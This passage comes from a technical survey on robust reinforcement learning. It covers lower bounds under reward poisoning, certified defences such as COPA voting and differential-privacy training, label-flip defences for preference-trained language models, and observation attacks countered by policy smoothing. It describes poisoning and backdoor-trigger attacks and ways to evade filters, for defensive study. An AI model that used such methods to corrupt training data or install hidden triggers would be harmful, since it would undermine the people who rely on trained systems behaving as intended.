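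No learner can avoid the C term in general. For the first C rounds, an attacker can make the rewards look like those of a different task, in which another action is best. A learner that would do well in that other task has to choose the wrong action for the real task in most of those rounds. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves a corresponding lower bound for learners that build a model of their environment. With d features and episodes of H steps, the loss from corruption is at least about dCH, which matches the paper's upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

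The learner that Ye and colleagues propose needs to know C, or the trainer must set a tolerance in advance. If the true corruption is within the tolerance, the bound holds with the tolerance in place of C. If it is higher, the guarantee no longer holds. A tolerance of about √T adds little to the regret, which grows as √T anyway. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* proved that an attacker who tampers by about √T in total can install any policy in a learner whose regret is about √T. A learner that withstands more tampering must therefore have higher regret even when nobody attacks it.

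### When a fixed share of episodes is false

All these bounds become useless if the attacker can corrupt a constant share of the data, because C then grows as fast as T. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who controls a share ε of the episodes. The attacker sees each action and its true result, and can then report any reward and any next state.

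They prove that for every learning algorithm there is a task in which, with a probability of at least ¼, the learned policy falls short of the best return by at least

ε / (2(1 − γ))

With 1% of episodes corrupted and γ = 0.99, this shortfall is 0.5, while the highest possible return is 100 if average rewards lie between 0 and 1. More data can't remove the shortfall. The proof uses two tasks, with no single policy good enough for both, and an attacker who makes each task look like the other.

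If the false rewards also lie between 0 and 1, natural policy gradient, a standard method, limits the shortfall to roughly √ε without any special defence. For false rewards of any size, Zhang and colleagues add a filter. It fits the data, finds the records that most influence the fit, discards some of them and repeats until no group of records has an unusually large influence. The shortfall then grows roughly as ε^(1/4). Both results assume that training starts from states that cover those the best policy visits. For a version that must explore for itself, the bound on the shortfall grows as d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features.

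These formulas describe how the loss grows, and they rarely give a useful number. For a task with a table of states, the full bound on natural policy gradient is

√(|A|κε / (1 − γ)⁵)

times constants and logarithms that the paper does not spell out. |A| is the number of actions, and κ is 1 when the starting states are ideal. With two actions, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 14,000, although no policy can lose more than 100. To get it below 100, the attacker would have to control fewer than one episode in two million. In other papers the number of steps enters through an unspecified power, or the bound depends on a measure of complexity that nobody knows how to calculate for a large neural network. The trainer also has to know how much corruption there was. Certificates computed for one particular trained policy, the subject of the next section, avoid some of these problems.

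When Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on six simulated robots, it did far better than its bound. In 1% of the episodes, the attacker reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by up to 64. A standard learner failed completely, while the filtered version did about as well as a standard learner that wasn't attacked. With a factor of 100, the attack made the standard learner run the Half-Cheetah robot backwards. However, the filter finds extreme rewards most easily, and the attacker could adjust only the multiplying factor. An attacker who designed moderate rewards to evade the filter would be a harder test.

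### A game between attacker and defender

McMahan and colleagues treat defence as a game in which the victim commits to a policy and the attacker replies with the best attack on it. The victim needs the policy that performs best under the attack it provokes. A victim that prepares for only one known attack is still vulnerable, because an attacker could lie about its method to lure the victim into a policy that suits the attacker.

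If the attacker can falsify observations, even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute, because the victim can't be sure which state it is in. Without false observations, an optimal defence can be computed in polynomial time if the attacker only wants to hurt the victim, or if the task has a fixed number of steps, whatever the attacker's goal. Both results apply when the state is fully visible and any rewards the attacker can alter take finitely many values.

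When the number of steps is fixed, the calculation starts at the last step and works back to the first. At each step, for each state, it finds the attacker's best reply to each action, then picks the action that leaves the agent best off after that reply. Suppose an attacker can take over the warehouse cart's motors, but only in the aisle, and can send the cart back to the junction whenever it tries to reach the dock. The aisle is then worth at most 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and a right turn at the junction is worth at most 0.9 × 4.5, or about 4. The defended cart therefore turns left and takes the 5 at the shelf.

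The paper's example is a 10 × 10 grid with patches of lava and two unmonitored regions where the attacker can interfere. The ordinary best policy earned 3 without an attack, −100 when the attacker falsified observations and −160 when it overrode the agent's actions. The defended policy took a path between the two regions and earned 3 under any attack.

The victim has to know which manipulations are possible, which in this example means knowing where the attacker can act. Reward attacks raise a further difficulty because the victim's score in the game is based on the rewards it receives, including false ones. A defence that achieves a high reported reward may therefore not achieve a high true reward. The grid experiment did not include false rewards.

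### Training against many attackers

A trainer can also let the agent practise on poisoned rewards. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) do this in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The transformer first trains on many tasks, learning to predict the best action from a record of earlier actions and rewards. In a new task, its weights stay fixed and it learns from the growing record of its own actions and rewards. False rewards in that record can therefore mislead it even after training has ended.

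The researchers generated 200 tasks and trained a separate attacker for each, while training the transformer to name the best action despite the false rewards. In the main experiment, every task was a bandit with five arms whose average rewards lay between 0 and 1. The attackers could alter the reward on 40% of the steps and were penalized if their changes to the five arms exceeded a total size of 3.

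The table gives the regret over 500 steps in new tasks. Choosing arms at random would cost about 167.

| Learner | Attacker trained against this learner | Random false rewards | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with attack training | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Transformer without attack training | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
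| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust UCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

The researchers tuned the robust versions of Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit methods. Attack training helped the transformer a great deal against trained attackers, but not against random false rewards, which it had not been trained on. Most of the other learners did better than the transformer against random false rewards.

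The transformer was also vulnerable to a new type of attacker, another transformer that could react to the victim's behaviour. Against this attacker, the victim's regret rose to 88.1, about the same as for the standard methods. Training against such attackers reduced it to 37.1, but raised the regret against the simpler attackers from 22.8 to 38.0. Sasnauskas and colleagues call this last difference "quite small", but it is an increase of about two-thirds.

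In linear bandits, where the arms are related through their features, the attack-trained transformer had a regret of 2.5, compared with about 35 for a robust standard method. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the transformer has learned which tasks are likely, so it can discount rewards that no likely task would produce. In a small grid with two goals, the transformer earned 242 against its own attacker, and natural policy gradient earned 229 against an attacker trained for that method. The transformer had only one episode to learn the task, while natural policy gradient had a hundred. However, attack training lowered the transformer's total on true rewards from 307 to 267.

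The method has no proven guarantee, and it needs clean practice tasks with known best actions. When the researchers replaced 30% of those actions with the second-best arm, regret in the main experiment rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

### Checking some rewards at their source

A learner that can obtain a few true rewards can learn well without assuming any limit on the attacker. For example, an online shop worried about fake reviews might contact some of the reviewers to check that their reviews are real. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) ask how many such checks a bandit learner needs.

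Their simplest method verifies every reward until the learner has identified the best arm with an error probability of 1/T. From then on, the learner chooses that arm and ignores all further rewards, so false ones can't affect it. The expected number of checks is at most a constant times

Σ log T / Δᵢ²

where Δᵢ is the gap between the best arm's average reward and arm i's, and the sum covers all the other arms. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, this is about 1,400 checks, ignoring the constant. For a billion rounds it is about 2,100. If the gap is only 0.01, a million rounds require about 140,000.

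The learner's regret also grows only as log T, the best possible rate without an attack, even if the attacker falsifies every unverified reward. Rangi and colleagues prove that no learner can achieve this rate if its number of checks grows more slowly than log T. Their method has a small chance of never settling on an arm, so they also give a version of UCB that mixes checks with ordinary learning.

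Fixing the number of checks in advance gives weaker protection, because that many may be too few to tell similar arms apart. Against an attacker with no limit, any learner with N checks and K arms can suffer regret of at least a constant times T√(K/N) over T rounds. If the attacker can change the rewards by at most C in total and must do so before seeing which arm the learner picks, another algorithm keeps the regret to roughly the smaller of C and T/√N. With a million rounds and 10,000 checks, T/√N is 10,000, so the checks help only when C exceeds roughly that.

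Rangi and colleagues left multi-step tasks for future work. In such tasks, a learner might also have to verify where its actions led.

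## What can be guaranteed about a policy trained on poisoned data?

For a particular dataset and training method, a certificate of training gives the number of records an attacker could change without altering the policy's action in a given state, or without pushing its return below a given level. Theorems on corruption-robust learning rarely provide such a concrete number. The certificate covers the result of one training process, unlike the test by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, which evaluates an environment. The two main certification methods apply to agents that learn offline.

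### What the guarantee covers

A guarantee on an action covers one state. With such a guarantee, we might know that the warehouse cart still turns right at the junction, but not what it does in the aisle. A guarantee on return covers the whole run but allows any behaviour that earns enough. For example, guaranteeing that the cart earns at least 5 doesn't rule out an attacker's policy of always turning left at the junction, because that policy earns exactly 5.

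The guarantee also depends on what counts as one change. An attacker who edits a log after the runs have finished alters individual transitions, each of which records one step. An attacker who helps collect the data can falsify a whole trajectory, the record of a complete run. In a trajectory-level certificate, a falsified trajectory counts as one change, however many of its steps are false.

Neither way of counting depends on the size of a change. An attacker who lowers every reward by 0.01 has altered every record, which is more than any of these certificates covers. Some effective attacks, such as the one on the simulated vehicle in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, consist of many small changes.

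### A vote among separately trained policies

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, presented the first practical certificate for offline reinforcement learning against general poisoning, in which the attacker may change any part of a trajectory. Their method limits how many policies each false trajectory can reach:

1. Split the trajectories into separate parts, for instance 50. For video games, the program adds up all the pixel values in a trajectory, divides by 50 and uses the remainder to choose the part.
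2. Train one policy on each part.
3. In each state, let the policies vote and take the action with the most votes.

The rule in the first step assigns each trajectory to a part based only on that trajectory, so adding or deleting one never moves the others. Such a change affects one part and at most one vote. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes because the old and new trajectories may belong to different parts.

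Suppose nine policies vote on the cart's turn at the junction, with seven for right and two for left. An attacker who corrupts two parts can make the result 5–4, and right still wins. Corrupting a third part makes it 4–5. The vote therefore tolerates two changes. In general it tolerates

K = ⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

where n₁ is the number of votes for the winner, n₂ is the number for the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the runner-up would win a tie, it gets one extra vote in this formula.

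With 50 deep Q-networks, the vote tolerated an average of 16.8 changes per step in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. The average was 7.2 in a simulated motorway task and 2.1 in Breakout. The policies mostly agree in Freeway because the agent nearly always moves forward. In Breakout they often disagree just as the ball is about to reach the paddle, when one wrong move can lose it.

Wu and colleagues try to protect close decisions by pooling votes from recent steps. In their example, six policies split 3–3 in the current state, so changing one policy could reverse the decision. Over the last seven states, the same policies cast 36 votes for one action and 6 for the other, and the pooled decision holds even if two policies change. This works only if the right action seldom changes. In Breakout, pooling four steps cut the average score from about 60 to 15.

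Splitting the data lowers performance even without pooling. A single network trained on all the Breakout data scored 97.6 on average, though its scores varied widely, while the vote of 50 policies scored 60.3. The number of parts also limits the certificate, because 50 policies can never tolerate more than 25 changes, however large the dataset is. Tolerating more changes requires more policies, each trained on less data.

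### From votes to returns

To bound the return, Wu and colleagues search through every sequence of actions an attacker could make the voting policy take. For a given number of changes to the training data, their algorithm finds which actions could win the vote in the first state. It follows each action to the next state and repeats the calculation until the run ends. The lowest return on any path is the certified lower bound.

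In the warehouse, suppose the nine policies vote 7–2 for right at the junction and 8–1 for left in the aisle. Up to two changes can't overturn either vote, so the cart has only one possible path and the bound is 9. With three changes, the cart might turn left at the junction, which lowers the bound to 5. With four, it might also turn right in the aisle and go back and forth until time runs out, which lowers the bound to 0.

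The search checks each state separately, so it may combine vote changes that would require an attacker to corrupt different parts for different states, exceeding the attacker's total limit. The bound is still valid, but the true worst case may be better than the bound.

The number of paths can grow exponentially, so if two actions are possible at each of 30 steps, there are more than a billion paths. Wu and colleagues therefore certified only the first 400 steps of Freeway and 75 steps of Breakout, although they could cover all 30 steps of the motorway task. In these short Freeway and Breakout runs, 50 policies trained on clean data scored only 4 and 2, respectively. The search also needs a fixed starting state and actions that always lead to the same next state, since otherwise it would have to follow every chance outcome. Wu and colleagues suggest sampling these outcomes to get a bound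 that holds with high probability, but they don't test this.

The paper shows that when votes are pooled over several steps, an attacker who only wants to change the agent's action, whatever the new action is, can find the best attack in polynomial time. Deciding whether the attacker can install a particular action, as in policy induction, is NP-complete. A targeted attack is therefore harder to plan in the worst case, though not necessarily in a given task.

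### Training with noise

*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy instead of a split dataset. Differential privacy was developed to protect people whose records are in a dataset. It ensures that the published result would be much the same without any one person's record. The same property helps defend against poisoning, because an attacker gains little from a record that hardly affects the result.

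The training method adds random noise, so the same data can produce different policies. Let M(D) be the policy that results from dataset D, and let D̃ differ from D by at most r changes. The method is differentially private if, for every set S of policies,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D̃) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D̃ exchanged. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, no outcome can be more than about 1.65 times as likely with one dataset as with the other, apart from an allowance of 0.001.

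To achieve this for single transitions, the program limits how far each sampled transition can move the network's weights and adds Gaussian noise to every update. For whole trajectories, it calculates the update each sampled trajectory would cause, limits the size of that update, averages the limited updates and adds noise. More noise lowers ε but usually makes the policy worse.

The bound on return follows from the definition. Suppose every policy's expected return lies between 0 and b. For any level t, let S be the set of policies that return more than t. The definition then says that

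Pr[return > t with clean data] ≤ e^ε · Pr[return > t with poisoned data] + δ

The average of a quantity between 0 and b is the area under the curve of these probabilities from t = 0 to t = b. Integrating both sides gives J ≤ e^ε J̃ + bδ, where J and J̃ are the average returns from clean and poisoned training. Rearranged, this is

J̃ ≥ e^(−ε)(J − bδ)

For example, if J = 16.6, b = 30, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.607 × (16.6 − 0.03), or about 10.05. Allowing more changes increases ε. In the simplest form of differential privacy, allowing twice as many changes doubles ε to 1, which would lower the bound to about 6.1.

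The formula wastes some of what the definition promises. Applying the same argument to the shortfall, b minus the return, gives a second bound:

J̃ ≥ b − e^ε(b − J) − bδ

In the example, this bound is about 7.9, lower than the first bound of about 10.1. If the highest possible return were 20 instead of 30, this bound would rise to 14.4 and the first would stay the same. A trainer can use whichever bound is higher, but Liu and colleagues use only the first kind.

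They also certify actions by training 50 networks with different noise and taking a vote. Ignoring δ, if 90% of all the networks the method could produce would choose one action and 10% another, the first remains the most common choice as long as ε is below about 1.1. Because these percentages are estimated from only 50 networks, the program has to allow for sampling error.

Their strongest results come from Rényi differential privacy, a variant that bounds more tightly how a record's effects accumulate over many updates. In Freeway at the middle noise level, the certificate for an action covered an average of 58.7 altered trajectories with this variant, compared with 0.7 with the standard definition.

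### How much poisoning the certificates tolerate

Liu and colleagues ran both methods on the same datasets of two million transitions per game. The table shows their results for deep Q-networks. The last column gives the average number of altered trajectories that an action's certificate tolerates.

| Game | Training | Score after clean training | Trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Ordinary | 20.1 | – |
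| Freeway | COPA, 50 parts | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Middle noise level | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Highest noise level | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | Ordinary | 385.4 | – |
| Breakout | COPA, 50 parts | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Lowest noise level | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Middle noise level | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Highest noise level | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At similar scores, noisy training has a large advantage in Freeway but hardly any in Breakout. At the middle noise level, the Freeway score falls from 20.1 to 16.6 even without an attack.

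The reported gap is much wider for returns. When the return is guaranteed to fall by less than 50%, noisy training tolerates poisoning of 7.17% of the trajectories in Freeway, compared with 0.008% for COPA. In Breakout the figures are 2.05% and 0.0075%. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because COPA's appear to refer to the much larger datasets in the original paper. For Freeway, 7.17% of 976 trajectories is 70, while 0.008% of 121,892 is about 10. For Breakout, the numbers are about 75 and 16. Noisy training therefore tolerates about seven times as many poisoned trajectories as COPA in Freeway and five times as many in Breakout, rather than the 900 and 270 times suggested by the percentages. Its guarantees also cover full-length games and environments with chance events.

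The loss is also measured from a lower starting point. Half of 16.6 is 8.3, or about 41% of the score after ordinary training.

The guarantee covers far fewer altered transitions when they are scattered than when they are grouped into whole trajectories. At the middle noise level in Freeway, the certificate for an action covers an average of 145.5 altered transitions, or 0.007% of the dataset. The 58.7 trajectories covered by the trajectory-level certificate contain roughly 120,000 transitions.

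The simulated robot HalfCheetah has continuous actions, which COPA can't handle. Noise reduced its score from 96.5 to between 90.5 and 83.4, depending on the level. At the middle level, where the clean score was 87.0, Liu and colleagues compared the certified bound with two actual attacks on the rewards:

| Trajectories poisoned | Certified average return | Random rewards | Reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
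| 10% | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| 20% | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

The policies performed much better than the bound guarantees, but neither attack was designed to defeat this defence. A stronger attack might bring their performance closer to the bound, so the results don't show how much of the gap is due to a loose bound.

There are also two problems with the statistics. The estimate of J comes from 500 games, ten with each of 50 networks, and a standard inequality is used to allow for sampling error. At 99.9% confidence, the allowance is 8.7% of the range of possible returns, or 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 30. But the inequality requires independent samples, and ten games with one network share the same training noise. Counting each network as a single sample would raise the allowance to 8.3. The printed formula also adds the allowance, which should be subtracted to get a lower bound. If the experiments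 followed that formula, the reported bounds on return are too high.

### If the trainer has only poisoned data

The bound starts from J, the return after clean training. A trainer whose data may already be poisoned can't measure J, only J̃. Fortunately, if the poisoned dataset is within r changes of the clean one, the clean one is also within r changes of the poisoned one, so the guarantee works in both directions:

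e^(−ε)(J̃ − bδ) ≤ J ≤ e^ε J̃ + bδ

Suppose the trainer measures an average return of 16.6. With the same illustrative values as before, clean data would have given a return between 10.05 and about 27.4. The poisoning can therefore have lowered the return by at most 10.8, and it might not have lowered it at all.

The same reasoning applies to the votes in COPA. If the policies trained on suspect data vote 7–2 for a right turn, and the attacker made at most two changes, the clean vote would also have been for a right turn. If they vote 5–4, the trainer can't tell whether the clean vote would have been the same. Both arguments require a limit on the number of changes, which the trainer has to get from another source, such as the number of people who contributed data.

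### What a test can't measure

A trainer with a trusted simulator can measure the finished policy's return in it. For the HalfCheetah policies trained with 10% of rewards reversed, this would show an average return of 68.5, while the certificate guarantees only 48.8. Testing also measures the specific network the trainer will use, whereas the certified return is an average over the training noise, so an individual network may fall below it.

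The certificate is more useful before the data arrive, for instance when a company is deciding how many unvetted contributors to accept. It also helps when the policy can't be tested safely, which is a common reason for learning offline.

It also covers situations missing from the test. The definition of differential privacy applies to every set of policies, including those that turn left at a sticker. If clean training never produces such a policy, then with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, poisoned training produces one with probability at most e^0.5 × 0 + 0.001 = 0.001. The trainer doesn't have to know what the sticker looks like. This guarantee is much stronger than the one from the formula for average return. With b = 10, that formula guarantees an average return of only about 5.45 in a warehouse with stickers, compared with 9 for a clean cart.

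The trainer still has to assume that carts trained on clean data would ignore the sticker, which may not hold because networks can react unpredictably to unfamiliar images. The guarantee also applies only if the attacker altered no more records than the certificate covers. A backdoor attack that adds the trigger to a few steps in many trajectories could exceed that limit.

The vote in COPA could help monitor an agent during deployment, since the agent can calculate the vote's margin for every new observation. If the poisoning is within the limit and the margin is large enough, the action is the one that clean data would have produced, even when a trigger is in view. If the margin is small, the agent could stop or ask for help. Wu and colleagues don't test this use. An episode of Freeway took 79 seconds with one version of their vote and 2.5 seconds with a single network, so a robot might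 need faster hardware.

### Preference data and online learning

When a language model with fixed features learns from people's preferences by direct preference optimisation (DPO), swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a comparison shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this to defend against an attacker who can swap at most K pairs. The size of the shift is the same whichever answer was preferred, so the defender can calculate it from poisoned data. The defender then removes the K pairs that would shift the gradient most if swapped, and trains on the rest.

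For N pairs with shifts s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_N, the paper proves that the gradient differs from that of ordinary training on clean data by at most

(K·s_{K+1} + s₁ + … + s_K)/N + K·s_{K+1}/(N − K)

The first term covers the honest information lost with the removed pairs, and the second covers swaps among the remaining ones. If training stays in a bounded region, this also limits how far the final policy can move, but not how much return it can lose.

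The formula doesn't show that removing pairs is worthwhile. Without any defence, K swaps can shift the average gradient by at most (s₁ + … + s_K)/N, and the formula for the defended model already includes this term. With 100 pairs, each with a shift of 1, and 10 swaps, the limit is 0.31 with the defence and 0.1 without it. A tighter version of the theorem could favour the defence, but that version depends on the clean labels, which the defender doesn't have.

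The evidence that the defence helps comes from experiments on 160,000 comparisons, 30% of them swapped. When the attacker chose the pairs with the largest shifts, removing pairs cut the divergence between the trained policy and the clean one from 0.155 to 0.018. Yang and colleagues also penalised large departures from the starting model when defending against an attack aimed at a target policy. Removing pairs made less difference in that case, lowering the divergence from 0.130 with the penalty alone to 0.118.

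Another way to apply differential privacy to preference learning is to randomise each label before the learner sees it. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) studies how this randomisation interacts with label corruption, including corruption that occurs after the randomisation.

All these guarantees assume a fixed dataset, so they don't cover adaptive attacks on an online learner. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, treat the adaptive attacker's problem as an MDP whose states are the learner's parameters θ and whose actions are the false records z. They prove that for any function λ, the attacker's long-run average gain is at most

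max over θ and z of: E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) + g(θ)

where g is the attacker's gain at each step and θ′ is the learner's next set of parameters. Over a long run, the changes in λ cancel in the same way as the potentials in reward shaping. Every choice of λ gives a valid bound, so the defender looks for the one that gives the lowest.

For example, suppose a learner keeps a running average of feedback scores by moving its estimate a fraction η of the way towards each new score. Honest scores average 0, one score in ten comes from an attacker, and no score can exceed 5. If the attacker wants the estimate as high as possible, g(θ) = θ. Choosing λ(θ) = θ/η makes θ cancel out of the formula and leaves 0.1 × z, which is at most 0.5, so the attacker can't keep the estimate above 0.5 on average, however it times its scores.

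Bose and colleagues derive such bounds for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers. Their model assumes that honest data always come from the same distribution. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption because false rewards change what the agent does next, and therefore which honest data it collects. No comparable certificate appears to exist for a deep network that learns from its own actions while an attacker observes it.

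## What can be guaranteed when a deployed policy's observations are altered?

A policy trained on clean data can still fail after deployment if someone alters what it observes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial MDP to model this problem in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). It extends an ordinary MDP with an attacker ν and, for every state s, a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the agent. The agent sees ν(s) and chooses its action from π(a | ν(s)), while the reward and the next state still depend on the true state s.

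Suppose an attacker can make the warehouse junction look like the aisle and the aisle look like the junction. Disguising the junction makes the cart turn left too early, which reduces its reward by 4. An attacker who plans ahead can do more damage by disguising only the aisle. The cart then turns right in the aisle, returns to the junction, and keeps circling forever without earning any reward.

Against this attacker, a cart that ignored its camera and tossed a coin at every turn would earn about 6 from the junction. The best deterministic policy, always turning left, earns 5. In the aisle, always turning left does better, earning 10 compared with about 7.7 for tossing a coin. Zhang and colleagues prove that under attack a random policy may beat every deterministic one, and there may be no policy that is best in every state, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is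 best in every state.

### How small errors add up

An image classifier's mistakes don't affect which image comes next, but a policy's mistakes do. If an attack causes a wrong action on 1% of steps, about 63% of 100-step episodes will contain at least one. A single wrong action may end the episode or take the agent into states that it never met in training. Zhang and colleagues bound the total loss:

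V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D

V(s) is the policy's return from state s without an attack, and Ṽ(s) is its return under the worst attack. R is the largest absolute reward, and D is the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities that the attacker can cause in any state. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of R is about 19,800. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attack can't reduce the return by more than 100, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.5%.

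A trainer could instead apply a classifier's guarantee to each action separately. If no allowed alteration changes any action, the return can't change either. But if the guarantee fails at even one step, the return has no guarantee. This requirement is harsh because many actions hardly matter. In Pong, for example, a wrong move makes little difference while the ball is flying away from the paddle.

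### Adding noise to the observations

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, bound the return directly. Their attacker can divide a total budget B over the episode in any way:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B

where δₜ lists the changes to the observation at step t and ‖δₜ‖² is the sum of their squares. The defence, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in every observation before the policy sees it. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes, the noisy observations look nearly the same with or without an attack, so the results can't differ much either. More precisely, if some outcome has a probability of at least p without an attack, then its probability under any attack within the budget is at least

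Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

To see how this gives a bound on return, suppose each run of the warehouse cart ends after at most two turns. The cart then earns 9 at the dock, 5 at the shelf or 0 if it goes back to the junction. With noise on its camera, but no attack, it reaches the dock in 90% of runs and the shelf in another 8%. It therefore earns at least 5 with probability 0.98 and 9 with probability 0.90, and its average return is 5 × 0.98 + 4 × 0.90 = 8.5. The noise itself has cost it 0.5. Applying the formula to both probabilities gives the guaranteed average:

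| B/σ | Earns at least 5 | Earns 9 | Guaranteed average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 90% | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 78% | 7.8 |
| 1 | 85% | 61% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 52% | 24% | 3.6 |

In practice, the trainer has to estimate the probabilities from test runs. With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, the standard allowance for sampling error subtracts about 0.014 from each probability, which lowers the guarantee at B/σ = 0.5 from 7.8 to 7.6.

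The budgets allow only small changes to an image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image is 1/255, and changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by that much makes a change of size 84/255, or about 0.33. If σ is 0.1, the cart's guaranteed return falls to about 0.6 when an attacker does this to a single image.

### An attacker who watches the agent

The guarantee for image classifiers relies on comparing two distributions of noisy images that have the same shape but different centres. This comparison fails when an attacker adapts during an episode. For example, the attacker doesn't need to act if the noise at the junction has already sent the cart left, but can use the whole budget in the aisle if the cart turns right. The change to the second image then depends on the noise in the first, so the distribution of noisy observations over the whole run no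 longer has its original shape.

Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by working backwards from the end of the episode. Given everything that happened before a step, the attacker's remaining budget is fixed. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so in the worst case only the total size of the remaining changes matters, and the attacker does just as well by making them all immediately. Repeating this argument for each earlier step moves the whole budget to the first step, where the comparison for classifiers applies again.

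The bound is the worst case over every task and policy that could have produced the measured probabilities. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step task in which an attack reaches the bound exactly, so no tighter bound is possible without assumptions about the task. In most real tasks, attacks do less damage than the bound allows.

The certificate is useful for a single round of Pong but too pessimistic for a full game, which lasts until one player has scored 21 goals. Its formula covers the case where one early change ruins every later round, but in Pong each round depends very little on the one before. Attacking 21 rounds as hard as one takes √21, or about 4.6, times the budget. Matching that increase would require 4.6 times as much noise, which is more than the agent can tolerate.

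### Certifying single actions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify both actions and returns for agents that use Q-values. Several of the same researchers later developed the COPA vote for poisoned data. For a single action, the agent averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. The certified radius is

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

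where q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best action and the runner-up, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. Suppose Q-values range from 0 to 10, and the cart's averages at the junction are 8 for a right turn and 5 for a left turn. Then r = (σ/2) × (0.84 − 0), or 0.42σ. More noise raises σ but also tends to bring the averages closer together, so the radius is largest at some intermediate level.

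CROP bounds the return by searching every action sequence that the attacker could cause. This search is similar to the one in COPA and has the same limitations. The Q-value averages are also estimated from samples, so each one may be wrong. At 95% confidence per state, the confidence in the whole search drops below 50% once it includes 14 states that the attacker can alter. Wu and colleagues reply that attackers can usually alter only a few steps, but their own threat model allows changes at every step. A trainer can keep the overall confidence high by requiring much higher confidence for each state, but this requires a smaller radius or more samples.

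CROP's other method adds noise throughout the episode, as policy smoothing does, and bounds a percentile of the return. If the attacker can change each of H observations by at most ε, the formula contains ε√H/σ in place of B/σ. Wu and colleagues say in an appendix that their proof doesn't cover an adaptive attacker. But such an attacker's total budget is at most ε√H, so Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same formula for adaptive attackers.

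### What the certificates achieve and what they cost

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on balancing a pole, driving a car out of a valley, a single round of Pong and 250 steps of Freeway. For the pole and for Pong, at some attack budgets, the return guaranteed against any attack was higher than the return undefended agents achieved under one particular attack. When attacked, the smoothed agents did much better than the guarantee. The bound may be loose, or the attack may have been weak, since noise also makes an agent harder to attack.

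How much noise an agent can tolerate depends heavily on the task. Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine training methods in four environments. In Freeway, agents tolerated noise with σ up to 1.0 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In Pong, the suitable range of σ for most methods was 0.01 to 0.03, and the search could guarantee a nonzero return only for small changes. The certified radius in Pong rose and fell regularly with the ball's movement.

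The noise required for certification can greatly reduce ordinary performance. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which trains several agents to reach their goals without colliding, reports an average certified radius of 0.207 for its best-certified methods. But noise with σ = 0.10 cuts the success rate to about 65% even without an attack. The researchers therefore deploy the policy without noise and use the certificate only to check how smoothly the trained policy behaves. The deployed policy has no guarantee, because the proof applies only to the noisy one.

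Later work has tried to get more from the same noise. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds a lower bound on the average return directly by optimisation, instead of bounding the probability of each level of return. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend this approach to trainers who dislike variable returns. They bound the quantity

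(1/β) · log E[exp(β × return)], with β below zero

If the cart earns 9 or 5 with equal probability, its average return is 7, but with β = −1 this measure gives only about 5.7. In the experiments, training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, even for trainers who cared only about the average. Too much risk aversion made the policies overcautious and lowered the bounds again.

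Li and colleagues assume that the attacker alters only the first observation, which is unrealistic. But Kumar and colleagues prove that when B limits the total size of the changes, as in policy smoothing, spreading them over later steps can't make the worst case worse. The bound should therefore hold without the assumption.

### Training against altered observations and actions

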